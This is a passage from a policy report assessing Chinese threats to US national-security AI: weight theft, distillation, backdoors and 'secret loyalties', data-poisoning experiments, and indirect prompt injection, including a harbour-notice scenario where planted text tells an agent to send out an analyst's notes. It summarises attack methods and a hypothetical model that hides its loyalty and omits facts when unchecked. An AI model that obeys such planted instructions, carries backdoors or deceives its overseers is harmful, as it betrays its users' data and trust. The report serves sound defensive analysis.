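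RAND pointed to one clear leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second, by early 2024. The leaks came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and nobody has publicly blamed China for either. The lack of a known Chinese theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state operations.

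### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Answers that spell out the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the new model's answers and use the grades in training.

American companies object when competitors do this without permission. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Google described similar attempts against Gemini the same month. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It said that three Chinese developers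 had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, and replies that avoid topics China censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision and agents that operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools |

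DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about 1% of the total. The traffic averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce through legitimate use. Anthropic detected the companies by their repetition, with variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in other customers' requests to hide theirs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

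Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions. It matched technical details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in these conclusions, because it competes with all three developers and supports controls on chip exports to China. But OpenAI and Google reported the same kind of activity, and the US government has since endorsed the accusation.

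The White House first made this accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They also said MiniMax had used hidden instructions to try to convince Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product.

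The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for it. They also say that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released later versions of its models, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the advisory is less precise than its long lists make it seem.

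China rejects the accusation. In April its embassy in Washington called the White House claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The day after the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. American companies also face a charge of hypocrisy,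 because they trained their own models on other people's text, often without asking.

### Does distillation threaten government systems?

The three agencies described the harm from distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and most of their advice is for AI companies. On that description, distillation is mainly a commercial and strategic problem. It does not let a Chinese company access a US agency's system, read what analysts type, or change the model they use.

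Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation is also a security problem. Researchers have found dozens of People's Liberation Army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, so abilities taken from an American model could end up in Chinese weapons or hacking tools. Distillation also weakens the export controls meant to keep China behind, because a developer that copies answers needs less computing power to catch up. Both effects harm US security, but they do so by strengthening a rival, whether or not any US agency uses AI.

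Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is probably true, but it helps the Chinese state less than it helps criminals who might download the copy, since a Chinese developer can leave safeguards out of any model it builds. The size of the benefit from distillation is also uncertain. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios said the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities.

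Attackers could in principle practice on a distilled copy, as they could on stolen weights. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack strings developed on open-weight models sometimes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. But a copy trained on the original's answers has different weights and somewhat different weaknesses, so success on the copy only roughly predicts success on the original, and stolen weights would be better for practice.

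The proposed defence against distillation may pose a more immediate risk to agencies than distillation itself. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for very heavy use and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, making the answers less useful as training data. A defence contractor that runs thousands of similar queries a day could look much like a distiller, and if the provider misjudged it, the contractor would get slightly worse answers without knowing why. The defence would then compromise the integrity of answers used in national security work. This would also be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's requirement that no company degrade a system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge. Providers could avoid the problem by exempting government accounts or telling them about any such measure.

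Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's plans to counter distillation will worry China's developers much.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Tampering could turn a model against its users. Banerjee and Aarne divide it into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage unlikely at present, and it tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion can give a model a general slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find such a slant by asking enough political questions, but a backdoor is harder to find.

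The signal that sets off a backdoor is called the trigger. It might be a phrase, a string of random characters, or a situation such as working on a federal agency's code. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, for example American-style code and the name of a particular agency. The developer's tests might include the first but are unlikely to include both.

An attacker can create one in several ways.

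In a *malicious fine-tune*, the attacker trains the model further on examples that show normal, helpful answers except when the trigger is present, where they show the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns both, and because most of the examples are normal, its general abilities hardly change. The shipping assistant might summarise every company accurately except when a report mentions one particular port.

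*Edited weights.* Someone with access to a model's files can change its weights directly. Crude changes, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, cause damage that developers can see by comparing the model with saved copies. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security made a more careful edit, altering a small open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. The company then uploaded the model under a name one letter different from the original developer's.

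An attacker can prepare an altered model elsewhere and swap it for the real one, either at the developer or on the way to the agency. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this more than about crude edits. They add that an attacker could also replace the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation with a version that contains the trigger. Some common model file formats also let a file run ordinary program code when a computer opens it, so a malicious file can infect the machine even if the model inside is sound.

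*An insider.* An employee who works on the later stages of training can do any of these things with legitimate access. They can also see how the company filters its training data and design examples that pass the filters. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

A model with a secret loyalty would work for the attacker's interests in any situation, without the trigger that a backdoor needs, and would hide the fact. While a backdoored assistant omits one company's tankers when it sees a particular port name, a secretly loyal one might work out for itself which omissions would help China most, and make them only when no one was likely to check. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence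 to act this way, but might soon acquire them. That judgement needs regular review, because models have become much more capable since the study first appeared in January 2026. An attacker would still have to instil the loyalty without making the model worse at its job, and nobody has publicly shown this on a leading commercial model.

### The threat model and its one real case

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely ones. They largely dismiss ordinary criminals because theft and ransomware make more money. In their fictional opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives corrupt a popular coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. By the time anyone notices nine months later, banks, contractors and agencies have used it to write most of their new code. The scenario illustrates the danger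 of a shared base model, since the operatives need to succeed against only one company.

They think the main way to compromise a model is to poison its training data, which an outsider can do without breaking into anything. Their one real-world example is from 2025, when a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. He could later use that text to get past the model's safety rules.

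This case shows that one outsider with almost no money can affect what a near-leading model learns, but it has been taken to show more than that. Pliny did not touch DeepSeek's weights or have inside access. The attack unlocked the model for a user who already knew the phrase, which is much easier than making a model deceive an innocent user at the right moment. The target was also Chinese. Mahmood, who retells the story to Congress, reasons that China's intelligence services could do far more to American models. They probably could, but that is an inference from their resources, because the public record contains no Chinese attempt. The other precedents in *AI Integrity*, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, show that states sabotage important technology when they have reason to, but none of them involves an AI model.

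### Defences against tampering

Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of defence, and call all of them "significantly underdeveloped".

Infrastructure security is the most relevant to weights. The developer computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the finished model file and signs it. Changing even one of the model's billions of numbers changes the fingerprint, so an agency that recomputes it can detect a swapped or edited file. The method is cheap and works well, but it proves only that the file is the one the developer signed. If someone altered the model before the developer signed it, the fingerprint will still match. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed file to compare against. One proposal is to fill that gap with a rule that several people must approve any release and with detailed records of each training step, though storing all those records would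 be very expensive.

Data auditing checks what went into the model, and model auditing examines the trained model for signs of a backdoor. AI control is a precaution in case both fail. The agency monitors what the model does in use, gives it only narrow tasks, and keeps it away from anything it could badly damage. For the shipping assistant, a second company's model might read the same reports, and an analyst would look into any disagreement. An omission would then go unnoticed only if both models had the same backdoor.

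The paper also recommends that the government run practice attacks on AI companies. Because few people are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning, it suggests that intelligence agencies' teams try to break in, while specialist companies start with the access an intruder would have and try to corrupt a test model. These exercises would provide measured success rates for each step of an attack, which the public record lacks.

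### Assessment by the four links

US agencies have publicly attributed distillation to named Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. A court has convicted a man of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. No one has publicly attributed the theft of model weights or tampering with an American model to China.

Distillation is not a threat path to government systems because it does not affect them. Theft and tampering need a closer look.

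| Link | Theft of weights | Tampering with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | China has broken into well-defended networks, and an insider has taken other AI secrets. The thief must also get very large files out. | The same routes apply. The attacker needs permission to change files but has little to carry out. |
| Mechanism | Near certain, because a complete copy runs like the original. | Experiments have produced working backdoors. Secret loyalties are mostly theory. |
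| Survival | The thief has to escape notice only until the copy is out. | The change has to survive file checks, later training, testing and use. |
| Effect | Indirect. The copy helps China build its own systems and prepare attacks on American ones. | Direct, but only if the altered model reaches the right system and the trigger appears there. |

Theft is more likely than tampering, although tampering would be more dangerous if it worked. The hardest step in stealing a model is getting access to it. Tampering has to succeed at every step, and an intelligence service that can already change files inside an AI company could probably steal useful secrets more easily.

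China seems unlikely (perhaps a 30% chance) to steal the weights of a leading American model in the next year. There is almost no chance (perhaps 2%) that a model altered by China will seriously harm a US national security system in that time. Both estimates are informed guesses made with low confidence, and the best evidence for or against them is probably classified or held inside the AI companies.

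Some findings would justify raising these estimates. For theft, they include an indictment that mentions model weights, or a Chinese system that reproduces quirks of an unreleased American model. For tampering, the clearest would be a backdoor in a model already in government use, or a file at a supplier or agency that fails its fingerprint check with no innocent explanation.

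## Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model is trained on or retrieves, to change its behaviour. The attacker does not need access to the model's files. Banerjee and Aarne call it the main way to compromise a model, but their argument is based on the public web. Agencies also depend on smaller, more private datasets, some of which are much harder for an outsider to reach.

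### Four places to plant it

In the first stage of training (pretraining), a model learns mostly from the public web, where anyone, including Chinese intelligence officers, can plant a page or a comment. The agency that later buys the model does not control this text and usually cannot find out what it contained.

The old shipping reports an agency uses to fine-tune its AI assistant come from people the agency knows. To poison the reports, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit one of those people or break into that person's network. A small contractor is probably the easiest target.

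*Human ratings.* Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind they prefer. A rater paid by a foreign intelligence service could rate the wrong answers highly. If the supplier also trains on feedback from government staff, a single disloyal analyst, or a hacker using an analyst's account, could have some influence on the model.

*Document stores.* An attacker can poison the documents that a deployed assistant looks up. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes effect as soon as the assistant retrieves the poisoned text. If an agency copies public websites into the document store, anyone can plant text in it through those sites. Only cleared staff can add to a store of classified reports, but those reports include information from foreign sources and intercepted messages, and spy services have long fed each other false documents.

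### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain share of its training data. This would make larger models safer, because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to plant more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

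The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They measured how random the output was by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

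With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. A hundred documents were not enough to cause this.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model learned from 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poison was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

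of its training data. For the smallest model the same documents made up 0.0035%, about 22 times as large a share, yet the attack worked about as well on both. What mattered was the number of poisoned documents.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an open model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

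This is strong evidence about a rather harmless attack. Any user would notice gibberish, although an attacker might use it to make a model useless on a chosen topic. Thirteen billion parameters was small for a commercial model even in 2025. The team did not put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

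Anthropic also suggested that the number 250 may not matter much to an attacker, because the hard part is getting any page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Getting planted text into the training data

In the best-known early demonstration, from 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined large public datasets of captioned images. Such a dataset is often just a list of web addresses, and developers download the contents themselves. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone could buy the domain and change what developers would download. About $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of one dataset, LAION-400M, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Carlini's team also noticed that Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at predictable times. A vandal who edits pages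 just before a copy is made can get false text into it before a volunteer corrects the page. Up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is at risk, according to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025).

Both methods depend on particular sources that their owners can protect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters of one openly documented training dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

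0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. Automated posting could easily do that. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents in the earlier study. Commercial developers may also filter their data more strictly.

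Graf and colleagues then checked whether such comments would change a model's opinions. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained as assistants on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the slant had almost disappeared. Larger models lost proportionally more of it than smaller ones.

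### Poison that survives later training

Backdoors seem to last better than slants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can change that program at any time, one planted command would allow almost any later attack.

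One version of the trigger was a file path containing the name of the company Anthropic, something that occurs naturally on the victim's machine. Each agent made 32 attempts at every test request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger the agents almost never issued it, and ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor. An agency's name could presumably work as well, and the attacker would then need no access to the agency, because its own folders would set off the backdoor.

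The attack depended heavily on how the poison was worded. The 92.7% fell to 3.2% when the planted documents were transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a routine note about a software fix. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns such a statement as knowledge, which later training in tool use doesn't correct. This may also explain why slants fade. Clean training includes many ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference. It contains no examples with the trigger, so it may leave the triggered behavior intact.

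The experiment used about 500,000 short poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million pages to plant that many through comments, although a state could publish its own websites instead. Hu and colleagues also ran a test with only 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That figure is from a single training run, and they did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

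The command would also fail on a classified network with no route to the attacker's server. On a connected machine, an agency could require a person to approve any command that downloads and runs a program.

The difficulty of poisoning a large model therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are always enough, that attack takes no more work against a model of this size than against a small one. If a harmful backdoor needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker has to plant 15 billion tokens, or about 75 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the number or the share matters. The 13-billion-parameter model from 2025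 still appears to be the largest in any published experiment on poisoning pretraining data.

### Fine-tuning sets, ratings and document stores

Experiments on fine-tuning have used larger commercial models, because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to admire a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that referred to the subject. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as one describing an API as "a software intermediary". Other models trained on these answers still expressed admiration for the subject. One of them, GPT-4.1, named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers to relevant questions.

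The poison survived all eleven filtering methods tested. A model given a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. When another model reworded every reply, GPT-4.1 still chose Reagan 60% of the time. Another version of the attack used mentions of Reagan as a trigger that made models more likely to favour Catholicism.

A contractor for the shipping agency could therefore supply thousands of accurate examples that never mention a certain company and still bias the assistant towards that company. However, nobody has shown that a planted preference would carry over into professional summaries. The attack also depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike the 250-document result. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and even in the version with a trigger, half the examples were. A contractor who writes the whole dataset could reach those shares,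 but someone who slips in a few dozen examples could not.

In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

There is less research on poisoning the human ratings used in training. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used poisoned ratings to plant a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt made the model give harmful answers. Poisoning ratings seems to offer a foreign intelligence service little that poisoning fine-tuning data does not. A developer can also outvote one bad rater by collecting several ratings of each answer.

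Poisoning a document store takes the least false data. In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, researchers planted five false documents for each question they wanted to corrupt, and the system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The store held millions of texts, but this offered little protection because the search selects only the few passages that best match a question, and the false documents were written to match. The attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask, but some questions are easy to predict. An agency that follows foreign shipping, for example, would probably ask where a particular tanker is.

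A careful analyst would ask who wrote a report before believing it, but an AI assistant may give a week-old website as much weight as a government notice. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, Lawfare, 2026) warns that growing reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The most cited case is Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, which used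 different questions, found that chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in only about 5% of answers. The study attributed this more to a shortage of better sources on obscure subjects than to deliberate manipulation.

Many of these chatbots search the web before they answer. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page probably found it in that search, and may have learned nothing from the network in training. The network is therefore better evidence of poisoned search results than of poisoned training data. An agency's assistant has the same weakness if it searches the open web.

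China says it is a victim of data poisoning. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security called contaminated training data a national security risk, according to Zou (2025), *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, in the state-run China Daily. The ministry issued another warning on 21 April 2026, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). The OECD incident database entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* describes a covert trade in planting false data in AI models, made worse by "foreign interference". An AI system wrote that summary, and some of the harms it lists are commercial, such as misleading product recommendations. The warnings show that the ministry, which also spies on the United States, understands poisoning and takes it seriously. This is weak evidence that it could poison US AI systems, but it isn't evidence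 that it has done so.

Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, discussed poisoning before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission nine days after the ministry's warning, at the same hearing as Lin. In Staheli (2026), *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, she warns of a "data monoculture", in which poison in one widely shared collection of web text could reach several American developers' models at once. She describes a hypothetical attacker, names no Chinese operation, and says that poisoning is a general problem in machine learning, whatever country a model comes from.

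No one appears to have publicly attributed the poisoning of a US government AI system to China. The closest thing to an official claim that hostile poisoning is already happening is in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the NSA and allied agencies issued in March 2026. It states that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", without naming an attacker or a victim. The report it cites, the NSA's 2025 guidance, explains how poisoning works and what it might cost but seems to document no hostile case. The agencies may have secret evidence, but "confirmed" is too strong for what is public. The clearest real case of poisoned training data is still Pliny's, and its target was not an American model.

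### The NSA's guidance on data security

The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include owners of national security systems. Its advice on poisoning combines three main methods.

An agency should use authoritative sources where it can, and log where each piece of data came from and who changed it. People should be able to add to the log but not rewrite it, so that nobody can hide a change and investigators can trace bad data to its source.

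Whoever compiles a dataset should record a cryptographic fingerprint of every item, and users should discard any item that no longer matches its fingerprint. This stops attackers from poisoning the dataset by buying expired domains and replacing the content there. Anyone who revises the data should digitally sign the new version.

Before training, developers should filter their data by looking for anomalies and removing suspicious or false material. The NSA says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods for web-scale data and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

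These methods suit data that an agency controls. If the shipping agency signs its fine-tuning examples, a hacker cannot alter them unnoticed. But as with model files, signatures miss any change made before publication, a limit the allied guidance of March 2026 acknowledges. Text gathered from the open web has no trusted original to compare against. The NSA advises organisations not to use such data until they can check it properly. An agency that buys a commercial model can hardly follow that advice, because the developer has already used the data. The agency can ask the developer to certify that the training data held no known compromised material, but this would not cover anything the developer failed to notice.

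Some of the NSA's advice is outdated. It suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that 20 times as much clean text made almost no difference. It also suggests trusting a web item only if it appears on many different sites. That stops a lone vandal, but a network of 150 sites that copy one another would easily pass this test. The NSA also tells operators that abrupt changes in a system's performance are more likely to mean an attack, and gradual ones a natural shift in the data, but a good backdoor causes neither until its trigger appears.

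### Assessment by the four links

| Place | Access | Mechanism | Survival | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Open to anyone, but filters remove most planted comments | Shown for gibberish in models up to 13 billion parameters, and for harmful commands up to 4 billion | Backdoors can outlast later training, while slants mostly fade | Hard to aim at one agency, but could reach many |
| Fine-tuning sets | Needs a contractor, an insider or an intrusion | Shown on commercial models | Subtle poison passed every filter in one study | Can target a single agency |
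| Human ratings | Needs raters or their accounts | Shown in a few experiments | Other raters may outvote it | Probably similar to fine-tuning |
| Document stores | Open to anyone if the agency copies public pages | A few documents per question were enough in an experiment | Nothing to outlast, but an analyst may check the source | Immediate, on the questions the attacker foresaw |

The public evidence for most of these links comes from experiments. There are documented cases of outsiders poisoning web text and, less clearly, lookup, but no case at any of the four places has been attributed to China.

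China would most likely poison an AI system through its document stores. Poisoning them is cheap, requires no knowledge of how a developer trains its models, and resembles the deception that intelligence services already practise. Poisoning web text is harder to time, because the attacker has to plant the text before the developer collects its data, then wait months for a model that may never reach the intended agency.

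It is very unlikely (perhaps a 7% chance) that documents planted by China will cause serious harm through AI used in US national security in the next year, and there is almost no chance (perhaps 2%) that poisoned training data will. Confidence in both judgements is low, because nobody has published measurements on models of the size agencies use, and an agency that traced a wrong answer to a planted document might well keep the discovery secret. The estimate for training data should go up if researchers plant a harmful backdoor in a much larger model with only a few hundred documents, and the estimate for planted documents should go up if investigators find false reports written to match the questions analysts ask.

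## Instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

An attacker can plant a document that contains instructions rather than false facts, and an AI agent that reads it may carry them out. This is called agent hijacking. Researchers also call it indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of typing to the agent directly.

Unlike a backdoor, hijacking leaves the model unchanged, so the agent usually behaves normally again once the planted text is out of its input. A port notice with false information is poisoning, while one with an instruction to leave a company out of the agent's summary is hijacking, and one page can contain both.

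In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and writes prompts to get the model to break its safety rules, while in hijacking the user is the victim and may never find out. The US agencies claim that MiniMax used hidden instructions on Anthropic's coding agent, which would be closer to jailbreaking because MiniMax was the customer.

### Why it works

An agent's model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. For the shipping agent, that stream contains the developer's standing instructions, then the analyst's request, then each web page the agent opens. Markers show where each part starts, but the model has learned what they mean only from examples. Nothing outside the model stops it from treating a sentence on a web page as a command.

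CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, treats agent hijacking as a new case of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers largely fixed the same weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. This fix is hard to apply to a language model because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. An officer might reasonably ask an agent to open an email from the logistics office and carry out the request in it.

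Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's next and outside text last. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a web page but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

### An analyst's agent and a harbour notice

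Suppose an analyst asks the shipping agent to summarise forty Chinese-language web pages about a port. The agent takes notes as it reads, and these reveal which companies the analyst cares about. One page looks like a harbour notice, but a paragraph near the bottom tells any AI system reading it to send a copy of its notes to an outside address. The analyst will probably never see that paragraph, because they are using the agent to avoid reading the pages themselves.

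If the agent obeys, the harm depends on its permissions.

| What the agent can do | What a hidden instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read outside pages and write a summary | A summary that is slanted or leaves something out |
| Also open the analyst's other files | Private material in the summary, but still inside the agency |
| Also send messages or open outside web addresses | Theft of the notes and files |
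| Also run programs or change records | An intruder's program on the network, or altered records |

An attacker can therefore steal information through an agent only if the agent is allowed to read text from outsiders, see private information, and communicate with the outside. Stanfield IT, a computer services firm, calls this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these permissions prevents the theft. The shipping agent has to read foreign pages, so the agency would do best to remove its ability to send anything out.

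Commercial products have had this weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker use hidden instructions to extract data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers found the flaw in 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

### CAISI's early tests

CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Its four settings are office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack, each with simulated tools. In every test, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the data the agent reads while doing it contains a second, harmful task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. CAISI ran its agents on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one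 of the models most resistant to hijacking.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, so the original 11% was due more to the age of the attacks than to the strength of the model. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which the specialists had not used to develop them.

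CAISI also added harmful tasks closer to what a spy or criminal would want. In one, the agent downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted address. In another, it sent all the user's cloud files to a stranger.

CAISI tested the effect of repeated attempts by trying each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Some attacks must therefore have failed consistently, and repetition helped only with those that sometimes worked. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Attacks often got the model to run a malicious program but rarely to steal a large amount of data, which would do far more damage than, say, sending a harmless email to a stranger.

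### The 2026 public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts) and hijacked every model at least once. CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies worked on the study.

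To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contained instructions meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have seen a normal-looking list. An omission like that could harm an intelligence agency more than the theft of a file.

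Attacks succeeded from 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers were still finding new ways to succeed.

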